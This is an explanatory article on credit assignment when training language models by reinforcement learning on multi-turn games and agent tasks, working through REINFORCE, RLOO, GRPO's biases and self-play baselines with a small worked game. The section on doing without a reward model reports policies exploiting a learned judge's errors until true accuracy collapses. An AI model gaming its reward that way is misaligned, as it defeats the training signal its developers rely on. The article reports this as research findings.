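# Credit assignment over multi-turn interactions when training language models without a learned reward model

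## What does it mean to assign credit across the turns of a game?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence deserve credit or blame for the outcome. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem back to 1961 and describe it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from finite experience. Feedback tends to arrive late and carry little information about its causes, so it is hard to tell a lucky result from one that good decisions produced.

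Credit assignment becomes a problem when developers train language models on games and other tasks that take many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software. Often the only reward comes at the end. A game of forty moves yields a single win or loss, and the training procedure must use that result to make each move, and the reasoning the model wrote before it, more or less likely. Some developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score the steps. Others do without one and use the final result, the rules of the game and statistics they gather from the games.

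### From tokens to turns

A language model produces text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. To have the model play tic-tac-toe, a program gives it the board as text. The model generates reasoning about threats and free squares, then a move in an agreed format. The program reads the move, updates the board, gets the opponent's reply and shows the model the new position.

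A turn is one complete response from the model, including both its reasoning and its move, followed by the opponent's reply. In other tasks, the reply may come from a search engine or a code interpreter. A trajectory is the full record of one game as one player sees it. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each situation.

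Researchers describe this process at two levels. In a token-level decision process, each token is an action, and the state (the situation in which the model acts) is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. This suits a mathematics problem, where the model writes one long answer and a program checks it afterwards. Nothing from outside intervenes between tokens, so the next state is the previous text plus one more token.

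Games have more structure. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a model with four billion parameters on tic-tac-toe and on small versions of poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi, and they argue for a turn-level decision process. There the state $s_k$ is the state of the game at the start of turn $k$, and the action $a_k$ is the model's entire response. The two levels fit together because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

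$$\pi(a_k \mid s_k) = \prod_t \pi(o_{k,t} \mid s_k, o_{k,<t})$$

where $o_{k,t}$ is token number $t$ of turn $k$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Making a response more likely therefore means making its tokens more likely on the whole, and most of those tokens are usually reasoning.

Between turns, events outside the model affect what happens next, such as an opponent's move, a new card or a web page that fails to load. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that the model often observes only part of the state, as a poker player does, so the current position may not contain everything relevant. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) typically treat the whole history of the interaction as the state. This choice matters in poker, where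 earlier bets are evidence about the hidden cards, but hardly matters in tic-tac-toe, where the board shows everything relevant.

Zhang puts a single reasoning response at about 500 tokens for easy school problems and above 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Tasks with an environment run from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 tokens or several times that. One software-engineering set-up cited in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Credit for a single success-or-failure result has to be divided among all the turns, and then among the tokens inside each turn.

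### A game small enough to solve

Real games are too large to work out the correct credit for each move by hand, so a small example helps. In the A/B game, the learner moves twice. It first plays A or B, then C or D, and initially chooses each option with probability 1/2. The opponent's play and chance also affect the result. The learner wins with probability 0.9 after A–C, 0.3 after A–D, 0.5 after B–C and 0.1 after B–D. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0. This is an outcome reward, set by fixed rules and given only when the game ends.

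The return from a turn is the sum of all rewards from that turn to the end of the game. Some applications shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners who train language models normally leave it out. In the A/B game, the return is the same from both turns, either 1 or 0.

The value of a position is the expected return from there if the policy keeps playing as it does now. After A, the learner plays C and D half the time each, so the value is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6. After B, the same calculation gives ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.3. The value at the start is the average of these two, 0.45.

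The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the position where the player took it. Action A moves the player from a position worth 0.45 to one worth 0.6, so its advantage is +0.15.

| Position | Value | Move | Expected return after the move | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | A | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| Start | 0.45 | B | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| After A | 0.6 | C | 0.9 | +0.3 |
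| After A | 0.6 | D | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| After B | 0.3 | C | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| After B | 0.3 | D | 0.1 | −0.2 |

These numbers depend on the current policy as well as the game, so the correct credit for a move changes during training. If the learner learned to always play C but still chose A and B with equal probability, the position after A would be worth 0.9, the position after B 0.5 and the start 0.7. The advantage of A would rise to +0.2, although nothing about A had changed.

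The definition of credit as advantage is less settled than the table may make it seem. Pignatelli and colleagues find broad agreement on the informal idea of credit but little on its mathematical form, and they offer no definitive answer. Zhang adds that an action's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. Advantage compares a move with the policy's average behaviour, which puts B at −0.15. Compared directly with A, B is worse by 0.3. Advantage is still the usual working definition, largely because it fits directly into the training update.

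### How credit becomes a training update

Most of the methods in use adjust the model by a policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return. The direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big( \sum_k \Psi_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the games that the current policy plays. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the change to the weights that makes response $a_k$ more likely. The factor $\Psi_k$ is a single number, and it is the credit. If it is positive, the update makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

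The formula contains no description of the opponent, which is convenient, since usually nobody has one. The probability of a whole game is a product of the policy's probabilities and those of everything else: the opponent's replies, the shuffle of the cards. Its logarithm is a sum, and the terms for the opponent and the cards do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish when one takes the gradient. (If the opponent is a copy of the learner, this holds as long as one treats the copy as fixed during the update.)

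Lambert lists several valid choices of $\Psi_k$, including the total reward of the trajectory, the return from turn $k$ onwards, that return minus a baseline, and the advantage. With exact values and an average over infinitely many games, all of these would give the same gradient. Real training uses a finite batch of games, so the choice affects the gradient estimate.

An estimate from a finite sample can be wrong because of variance, which is the scatter from one sample to the next, or bias, which is an error in the average that remains however much data one collects. For example, the position after B has a value of 0.3, which one could estimate by playing ten games from there. This method has no bias, because the average of many such estimates would be right, but a single batch of ten could easily mislead, since exactly one win and exactly five wins each turn up about one time in ten. Writing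 down 0.5 for every position would have no variance but would have a bias of 0.2 in this position, which more games would not reduce. Training updates can also have variance and bias, and gradient bias is an error in their average direction.

Lambert attributes the high variance of plain policy gradients to the small number of games behind each estimate, and expects it to be worse when rewards are sparse, because the returns are then zeros and ones and do not cluster closely. The standard remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the return. The baseline may depend on the position but not on the action being judged. It then does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. Any changes to those probabilities therefore cancel out, and a baseline that multiplies all the changes equally contributes nothing on average.

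The natural baseline is the value of the position, because the return minus the value equals the advantage on average. The value is rarely known, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, instead uses the average result of several attempts from the same starting point.

### Rules, reward models, judges and critics

People often confuse the four kinds of program that supply numbers to a training run, because each takes in text and outputs a score.

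A rule-based reward is a fixed computation. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known answer, and for a programming problem, it runs tests. Yuan and colleagues compute their reward from the outcome of play: a win or loss in tic-tac-toe, chips won or lost in poker, and a shared point for each card successfully played in Hanabi.

A reward model is a network trained to score responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers sample pairs of responses from an initial model and ask people which they prefer. They then fit a scoring function $R$ so that the probability of preferring $a_1$ to $a_0$ equals $\sigma(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores into a probability.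 A process reward model is a variant that scores separate steps and is trained on step labels.

A language-model judge does not need such fitting. Developers give an existing language model the criteria, the question, the response and sometimes the correct answer, then convert its written verdict into a number.

A critic is a network trained to predict the expected return from a position, so a perfect critic for the A/B game would output 0.6 after A and 0.3 after B. Something else, such as the rule that a win is worth 1, defines the reward, and the critic only estimates how much of it is still to come. Lambert distinguishes critics from reward models by where their training targets come from. A reward model that predicts whether an answer will turn out correct learns from a fixed collection of labelled answers, whereas a critic learns from games that the current policy has just played, so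 its targets shift as the policy changes. A training method can therefore include a critic without having a reward model.

These categories sometimes overlap. Developers can produce labels for a process reward model by letting the policy continue from intermediate points and recording how often it succeeds, which makes that model similar to a critic. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to judge how well other models operate computer software. This model works like a judge, but it also counts as a reward model because it was trained for this purpose. A method can also score steps without giving them different credit. The *SeekJudge* model scores each step as well as the whole trajectory, but the paper's default training procedure uses the step scores only as an average and gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage.

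### Why do without a reward model?

Labeling each step costs more than labeling only the result. Wan and colleagues had people mark 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect for a test set of 278 computer-use tasks, and only about 500 were errors. Lambert attributes much of the interest in language-model judges to the price of human preference data.

A more serious worry is that training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the update makes that kind more common, whether or not it is any good. In one run reported by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model trained on school mathematics with a somewhat larger model as judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, the true success rate collapsed once the policy began to exploit the judge's errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents a similar failure with a model fine-tuned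 to verify mathematical answers. The verifier did well on a fixed test, but when it supplied the reward during training, accuracy dropped and the run eventually collapsed, while a run with a rule-based checker stayed stable.

Reward models are also least reliable on behaviour unlike their training data. The preference pairs come from an initial model, and Ackermann and colleagues point out that the reward model's accuracy depends on the policy staying near that model. Developers can collect fresh labels during training, which is expensive, or penalise the policy for moving away, which limits what it can learn. This seems a poor trade-off for games, because an improving player will keep reaching positions and plans that don't appear in any beginner's games.

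Scoring the individual steps of a long task is hard even without this pressure. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the best system at finding erroneous steps caught 43 percent of them, and slightly more than half of the steps it flagged had been marked correct by people. Errors are rare in that data, which makes the test demanding, but a process signal of that quality would still often penalize the wrong turn.

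Large-scale training has followed the same reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends using rules to check answers wherever the question allows, because rules resist manipulation. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then trained a model, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. They did not score the content of its reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

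Rules have their own drawbacks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, where no rule settles what a good answer is, and that the developers added learned preference rewards at a later stage for the full R1 model. Rules can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran a strong judge over about a thousand computer-use trajectories, and it disagreed with the rule on 71. People who checked those cases blind agreed with the judge more often than with the rule.

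Policies trained on scores from their own trained judge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than policies trained on the rules, a gap about 2.9 times its standard error. But with one of the two models they tried, policies trained on scores from either of two other judges did roughly five points worse than policies trained on the rules. A good learned reward can evidently beat a mediocre rule, but this is a weaker argument for learned rewards in tic-tac-toe or poker, where nobody disputes who won.

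Without step scores, feedback on a game is less detailed, because a rule for winning and losing scores the whole game but not the individual moves. *Think2SQL* (2025), on training models to write database queries, describes rule-based rewards that stay at zero for most attempts and notes that this sparsity complicates credit assignment.

### A win with the worse move

Suppose the learner in the A/B game plays B, then C, and wins. The return is 1, and subtracting the value of the start, 0.45, leaves +0.55. The simplest procedure, trajectory-level credit, gives this number to every turn, so B receives +0.55 even though its true advantage is −0.15. The credit error is the difference between the credit a turn receives and its true advantage. For B, this error is 0.70, which is larger than any advantage in the game.

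We can use the true values to break down the +0.55. B lowered the chance of winning by 0.15, and C raised it by 0.20, to an even chance. The remaining 0.50 was luck, since a player who reaches that position loses half the time and this one happened to win. We couldn't work this out from the record of the game alone, because it contains only the two moves and the win.

This case is not unusual. The learner wins one game in eight by playing B and then C, and a third of all its wins begin with B. After each win that begins with B, the update makes B more likely, although B was the worse move.

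## If only the final result is rewarded, what does each turn learn?

The simplest method credits every turn with the final result. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The model plays a game to the end, the rules return a result $R$, and the training program subtracts a baseline $b$ and applies the difference to all $T$ turns:

$$\hat g = (R-b)\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$$

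Here $\hat g$ is the gradient estimate from one game. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for using this old method on language models. One baseline it describes is the running average of all past rewards. In the A/B game, if the learner keeps choosing at even odds, that average settles at 0.45, the value of the start.

With that baseline, B gets the misleading credit of +0.55 after every win, but it leads to a win only 30 percent of the time. The other 70 percent of the time, its credit is −0.45. Over many games, B's credit averages 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.45 = −0.15, which equals its advantage, so there is no need to identify which wins were lucky.

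Averaging out the noise takes many games. The credit for B in a single game has a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so it takes about 84 games that begin with B to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.05.

### Comparing games from the same start

A running average works when every game starts alike. If the tasks differ, as with software bugs or dealt hands of cards, the average over all of them says little about any one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Kool and others, therefore samples a group of $G$ trajectories from the same start. The baseline for each trajectory is the average result of the others:

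$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad \hat A_i=R_i-b_i$$

Lambert points out that leaving out a trajectory's own result makes the baseline independent of the actions it judges, so the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives the same estimator for tasks with many steps, and there too every step of trajectory $i$ gets the one number $\hat A_i$. (A model that plays both sides of a game needs a baseline for each role, because moving first may be an advantage.)

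GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, averages all $G$ results, including the trajectory's own, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

Including a trajectory's own result seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. It turns out to be harmless. The sum of all results is $R_i+(G-1)b_i$, and dividing by $G$ and rearranging gives

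$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

*Le Critique* (2026) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) both point out that, before the division by $\sigma$, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's times a constant, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up for the difference. With one win in a group of four, for example, RLOO gives the winner +1 and each loser −1/3. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, turns these into +1.73 and −0.58.

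The full GRPO objective has two more ingredients, clipping and a division by length. Token $t$ of trajectory $i$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\hat A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token now divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The program adds up the contributions within each trajectory, divides the sum by $|o_i|$, the number of tokens the model wrote there, and averages the results over the group. The clipping limits how far repeated updates on the same games can move a token's probability. On fresh games the ratio is 1 and the clipping does nothing, so what remains is REINFORCE with a group baseline and two divisions, one by $\sigma$ and one by length.

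### Wrong credit, right update

The first move's credit averages out correctly. The second move's does not. With a baseline of 0.45, the average credits are:

| Position | Move | Average credit | True advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | C | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| After A | D | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| After B | C | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| After B | D | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

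After A, the learner is already doing better than average, so both of its next moves get 0.15 too much credit, while after B both get 0.15 too little. More games will not remove these errors.

They have no effect on the average update, though. The surplus of 0.15 is the same for every move available after A, so it cancels as any baseline does. It multiplies

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

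To check this, suppose a single weight controls the choice after A. When C and D are equally likely, raising the weight increases the log-probability of C at rate ½ and lowers that of D at the same rate. The credits in the table give an average gradient towards C of ½ × 0.45 × ½ + ½ × (−0.15) × (−½) = 0.15. The true advantages give ½ × 0.3 × ½ + ½ × (−0.3) × (−½), which is also 0.15.

Credit error and gradient bias are therefore separate things. Trajectory-level credit has plenty of credit error, but here it has no gradient bias.

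Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the credit of turn $k$ into parts that show where the error comes from. With $\mu$ for the average return from the start, and $Q(s_k,a_k)$ for the expected return after the move,

$$R-\mu=\underbrace{R-Q(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{what happened afterwards}}+\underbrace{A(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{true advantage}}+\underbrace{V(s_k)-\mu}_{\text{what happened before}}$$

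In the B–C win, the +0.55 for B is 0.70 − 0.15 + 0, and the +0.55 for C is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15. The first term averages to zero for every move. The last term doesn't, but it depends only on the position, so it cancels in the average update. Li and colleagues warn that the first and last terms can reverse an update, and they treat the last one as a source of bias. A single game can push the update the wrong way, as the B–C win does for B, but the average over games doesn't.

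*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), whose method GRAFT pools positions that recur across trajectories, makes the stronger claim that group-normalized advantages become "systematically biased at the step level". This is correct about the credit each step receives, as the table above illustrates, but it would be wrong about the direction of training, at least before the division by $\sigma$. The paper's main proposition compares methods by credit error, measured as the average squared distance between a step's credit and its true advantage, and does not address the direction of training.

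In the A/B game, that squared distance is 0.225 for the first move and about 0.18 for the second. Only 0.02 of the second move's distance comes from the systematic shift, and the rest comes from luck after the move. A good argument for shrinking the distance is that it lowers the variance of each game's update, so the method may well learn faster.

The cancellation holds only if the update uses the probabilities with which the model actually chose its actions. Li and colleagues describe two common ways of breaking this condition in long tasks. The program may show the model a shortened history during play but the full history during training, or it may train on long games that an older version of the model began. Both bias the gradient, whatever the credit rule.

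### Why counting only later rewards doesn't help

A move cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a standard refinement credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onward. This removes noise in games that pay out along the way, such as Hanabi with its point per card. When the only reward comes at the end, it changes nothing. Let $r_j$ be the reward at turn $j$, with $r_j=0$ for every $j<T$ and $r_T=R$. The return from turn $k$ is

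$$Z_k=\sum_{j=k}^{T}r_j=0+\dots+0+R=R$$

for every $k$. The opening move and the final move get the same return, and with a shared baseline they get the same credit.

Discounting makes the returns differ, but only according to how far each turn is from the end, not how much it contributed to the result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the return for turn $k$ as $Z_k=\gamma^{T-k}R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ is the last turn and $R$ is the final reward. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a reward of 1 for winning, the last move of a won game gets 1 and a move twenty turns earlier gets 0.36, even if the earlier move decided the game.

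In one example from a simulated shop, the task is to buy meat snacks in a particular flavour. Two trajectories make the same correct click on the same page, but one finishes in 8 steps while the other wanders and takes 23. A method that compares discounted returns at that page gave the click +3.33 in the shorter trajectory and −1.51 in the longer one. Discounting also changes the goal by making a slow win count for less than a quick one, which biases the gradient if only winning matters.

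### What a hundred turns cost

Unbiased updates can still be too noisy to be useful. To see how the noise grows with the length of a game, take a single weight of the model and write $u_k$ for its part of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$. Given the position, $u_k$ averages zero, so the $u_k$ of different turns are uncorrelated. Suppose each has variance $v$, and suppose the result has nothing to do with most of the choices. With the baseline at the average result, the variance of the update is then

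$$\mathrm{Var}\Big((R-b)\sum_{k=1}^{T}u_k\Big)\approx T\,v\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

It grows in proportion to the number of turns. The average update, meanwhile, comes only from turns where the choice matters.

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) turn this into a theorem. They call a turn routine if nothing the model does there changes the probability of any final result, and critical otherwise. When a programming agent has decided to look at the test failures, it hardly matters whether it runs the whole test suite or just the failing test, but it does matter which file it chooses to repair. The decision density $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical.

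Their measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average update divided by its standard deviation. They hold the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. A method that knew every turn's true advantage would then beat trajectory-level credit by a factor proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$. The proof needs some conditions:

- the critical part of the task stays the same as the game gets longer;
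- the model still makes random choices on routine turns;
- the effects of those choices on the weights do not line up over long stretches;
- the groups do not all end in identical results.

If the model is nearly certain what to do on routine turns, the gap is smaller.

Zhang writes in the survey that with 100 turns and a win-or-lose reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single response. Zhang argues that variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, so 100 turns give 100 times the variance. But the noise in a signal-to-noise ratio is normally a standard deviation, which grows by √100 = 10, so the ratio for one critical turn among 100 is about 10 times worse. Averaging out the extra noise does take about 100 times as many games, which is perhaps what the survey's figure should mean.

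The factor of ten also appears if every turn matters. The result minus its average is the sum of the moves' true advantages plus luck in the opponent's play and the cards. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the result. In the A/B game, that variance is 0.2475, of which the first move accounts for 9 percent, the second for 26 and luck for 65. With 100 turns, the average turn can account for at most one percent of the variance, so its advantage is typically no more than a tenth of the spread in results. The ratio of advantage to spread would fall by a factor of 100 only if each turn had a hundredth of the effect of a single decisive response and luck accounted for nearly all the variance.

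Pernot and Retault tested their scaling prediction in an artificial maze, where a small network must pick the right door at a few critical points and the choices in between don't matter. Exact advantages gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times that of trajectory-level credit when every turn was critical, and 17.4 times when only one turn in 51 was critical. The fitted exponent was −0.508, very close to the predicted −½.

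The effect on learning was much smaller. When one turn in 51 was critical, trajectory-level credit needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as turn-level credit to reach the same success rate. When every turn was critical, both needed about the same number. These counts exclude the extra games played to estimate values for the turn-level method. The maze is also very different from the setting of a real language-model agent, and Pernot and Retault did not measure decision density there.

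Ahmadian and colleagues thought variance was a less serious problem for language models than for other learners, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point. When they varied how much bias to accept in exchange for lower variance, the unbiased setting did best. But their experiments scored single responses, with no opponent or tool to add randomness. *Turn-PPO* (2025) gives such randomness as a reason GRPO's estimates become less stable over many turns. Zhang also attributes agents' repetitive behaviour and reasoning to noise in the estimates.

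### The biases that are real

The two divisions in GRPO do change the average update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified both effects and proposed Dr. GRPO, a version that removes them.

For a start with win rate $p$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the update from that start by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 at a win rate of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95. Bay and Yearick show that this amounts to maximizing the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the starts, instead of the average win rate.

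When the only rewards are wins and losses, the division leaves the average update direction for any one start correct. If every game begins from the same empty board against the same opponent, the division therefore mainly changes the step size. It matters when a batch mixes easy and hard starts. Bay and Yearick used one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how much of the total update would come from problems it solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time. In the limit of large groups, the share was 24.7 percent with the division and 13.9 percent without it.

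This bias is not necessarily harmful. In their simulation, which used a single adjustable weight per problem instead of a language model, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A developer who wants progress on hard problems may therefore prefer the biased version.

Length normalization is harder to defend because it penalizes each token of a long loss less than each token of a short one. If two losing trajectories both have an advantage of −0.5, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, dividing by the length $|o_i|$ gives each token −0.0005 in the short one and −0.000125 in the long one. Training then shifts probability from short losses towards long ones, though both are equally bad. Among wins, it favors short ones. No baseline can fix this, because the divisor depends on the response being evaluated. In a game,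 if the program counts tokens over all turns, the moves in a long defeat are penalized less than those in a quick one.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found some experimental evidence of the effect. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers, with the credit spread over the tokens, wrote longer outputs than a model trained only on correct answers. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They also found the same division by length in several public implementations of PPO, an older method, although PPO's published formula does not include it. Some of the growth in response length that people have taken for deeper reasoning may come from this division.

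### Groups that all win or all lose

If every trajectory in a group has the same result, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. For a group of $G$ independent games with win rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With a win rate of 0.1 and groups of four, that is 0.0001 + 0.6561, so about 66 percent of groups contribute nothing.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups that remain. Their theorem says that in groups with at least one win and one loss, the average baseline is too high for starts with a win rate below one half and too low for those above it. The average baseline in these mixed groups is

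$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

which for this example is 0.0999/0.3438 = 0.29, although the true win rate is 0.10. The reason is simple: a mixed group of four has at least one win, so its baseline cannot be below 0.25.

Their formulas also give the average credit for wins and losses separately. The last column here adds the groups that gave no update:

| Result | Result minus true win rate | Average credit in mixed groups | Average credit over all groups |
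|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.675 |
| Loss | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.075 |

In mixed groups, wins from a hard start get too little credit and losses get too much blame. Averaged over all groups, both the credit and the blame are exactly three quarters of their correct values, which is the constant $(G-1)/G$ from earlier. Many losses get no blame at all, which offsets the excess blame in mixed groups. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased without the restriction to mixed groups, but their title omits this qualification.

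The theorem therefore concerns credit error within a selected set of groups, the mixed ones. The other groups contribute exactly zero, so the average update over mixed groups is the overall average divided by the share of groups that are mixed. For a given starting point, this average update points in the right direction.

The balance between starts can change, depending on how developers refill the batch. If they replace an empty group with one from another start chosen at random, hard starts appear less often but count for more when they do, and without the division by $\sigma$ the two effects cancel. If they keep sampling the same start until they get a mixed group, a start with a 10 percent win rate gets almost three times its proper weight. Yang and colleagues propose giving hard questions extra weight based on past results, which improved accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The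 gain more plausibly comes from this extra weight than from correcting a wrong direction.

When every attempt in a group gets the same result, the group gives no update, and the main harm is that the attempts are wasted. On the mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick examined, 44 percent of groups of eight would give no update, as would 17 percent of groups of 64. The model had solved about 11 percent of the problems either every time or never in 64 attempts, and sampling more would help little with those. In tasks with many turns, more is lost than these percentages show, because trajectories with the same result may have gone very differently. *T2SPO* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a redundant search and then a successful purchase. If its result is above the group's average, training reinforces the search along with the purchase. If every agent in the group succeeds,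 training makes no use of the fact that some of them never made the search.

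## How is credit set when the model plays against itself?

In self-play, one model plays every side of a game, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *SPIRAL*, using tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a game with three cards and at most one bet) and a simple trading negotiation. The same weights play both roles, and the prompt specifies which role the model has. At the end of each game, the rules determine the reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rewards for role 0, which moves first, and role 1 therefore satisfy $R_1=-R_0$ in every game.

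Each game produces two trajectories, one for each role, and the update adds them up:

$$\hat g=(R_0-b_0)\sum_{k\in T_0}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)+(R_1-b_1)\sum_{k\in T_1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$$

where $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the turns of the two players. The same weights get credit for winning in one role and blame for losing in the other.

It is less obvious what this update maximizes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, point out that the return averaged over both roles is zero whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero too. The training procedure instead treats each player in turn as the learner and the other as a fixed part of the environment. Write $J_0(\theta_0,\theta_1)$ for the first mover's expected return when weights $\theta_0$ play first and $\theta_1$ second. The second mover's is $-J_0$, and the average update is

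$$\frac{\partial J_0}{\partial\theta_0}-\frac{\partial J_0}{\partial\theta_1}\quad\text{at }\theta_0=\theta_1=\theta$$

Each role gets better against the current version of the other, but this doesn't have to raise any overall score. When Liu and colleagues played their model against the version from 16 training steps earlier, it won 52.3 percent of games early in training and 50.9 percent near the end.

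The correct credit for a move also changes when the opponent improves. In the A/B game, A–C won 90 percent of the time because of how the opponent usually replied. If the opponent learns a better reply and that figure falls to 50 percent, the advantage of A drops from +0.15 to +0.05, even though the learner has not changed.

### Paying the first mover for moving first

If the first mover wins 70 percent of games and there are no draws, its average return is +0.4 and the second mover's is −0.4. A single baseline for both roles would be the average of all returns. That average is zero because each game gives one player +1 and the other −1, so subtracting it leaves the returns unchanged.

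| Role | Result | Share of the role's games | Credit with one baseline | Credit with role baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Win | 70% | +1 | +0.6 |
| First | Loss | 30% | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second | Win | 30% | +1 | +1.4 |
| Second | Loss | 70% | −1 | −0.6 |

If both roles share one baseline, the first mover's moves receive an average credit of +0.4 and the second mover's receive −0.4, whether or not the moves are good. Using a separate baseline for each role makes both averages zero and gives an unexpected win more credit than an expected one.

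A global baseline adds noise but does not bias the gradients, because its constant error of 0.4 cancels in the average update, as any baseline does. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to say that it leads to "biased gradients". In the example, using two baselines instead of one reduces the average squared credit from 1 to 0.84, or by 16 percent. The reduction would be 64 percent if the first mover won 90 percent of games, and zero in a balanced game.

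### SPIRAL's running mean for each role

Liu and colleagues call their remedy role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). For each game $G$ and role $p$, the program keeps a running mean $b_{G,p}$, which starts at zero. After each trajectory it updates the mean and then subtracts it:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

with $\alpha=0.95$. This is still trajectory-level credit.

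Because the update comes first, the baseline contains the result it judges. As with GRPO's group average, this only rescales the advantage:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-\alpha b^{\text{old}}_{G,p}-(1-\alpha)R_p=\alpha\,(R_p-b^{\text{old}}_{G,p})$$

The old mean comes only from earlier trajectories, so it is a valid baseline. Subtracting the updated mean instead makes every advantage 5 percent smaller. For example, if the first mover has a mean of 0.40 and loses, for a reward of −1, the mean falls to 0.33. The advantage is then −1.33, which is 0.95 times the −1.40 that the old mean would give.

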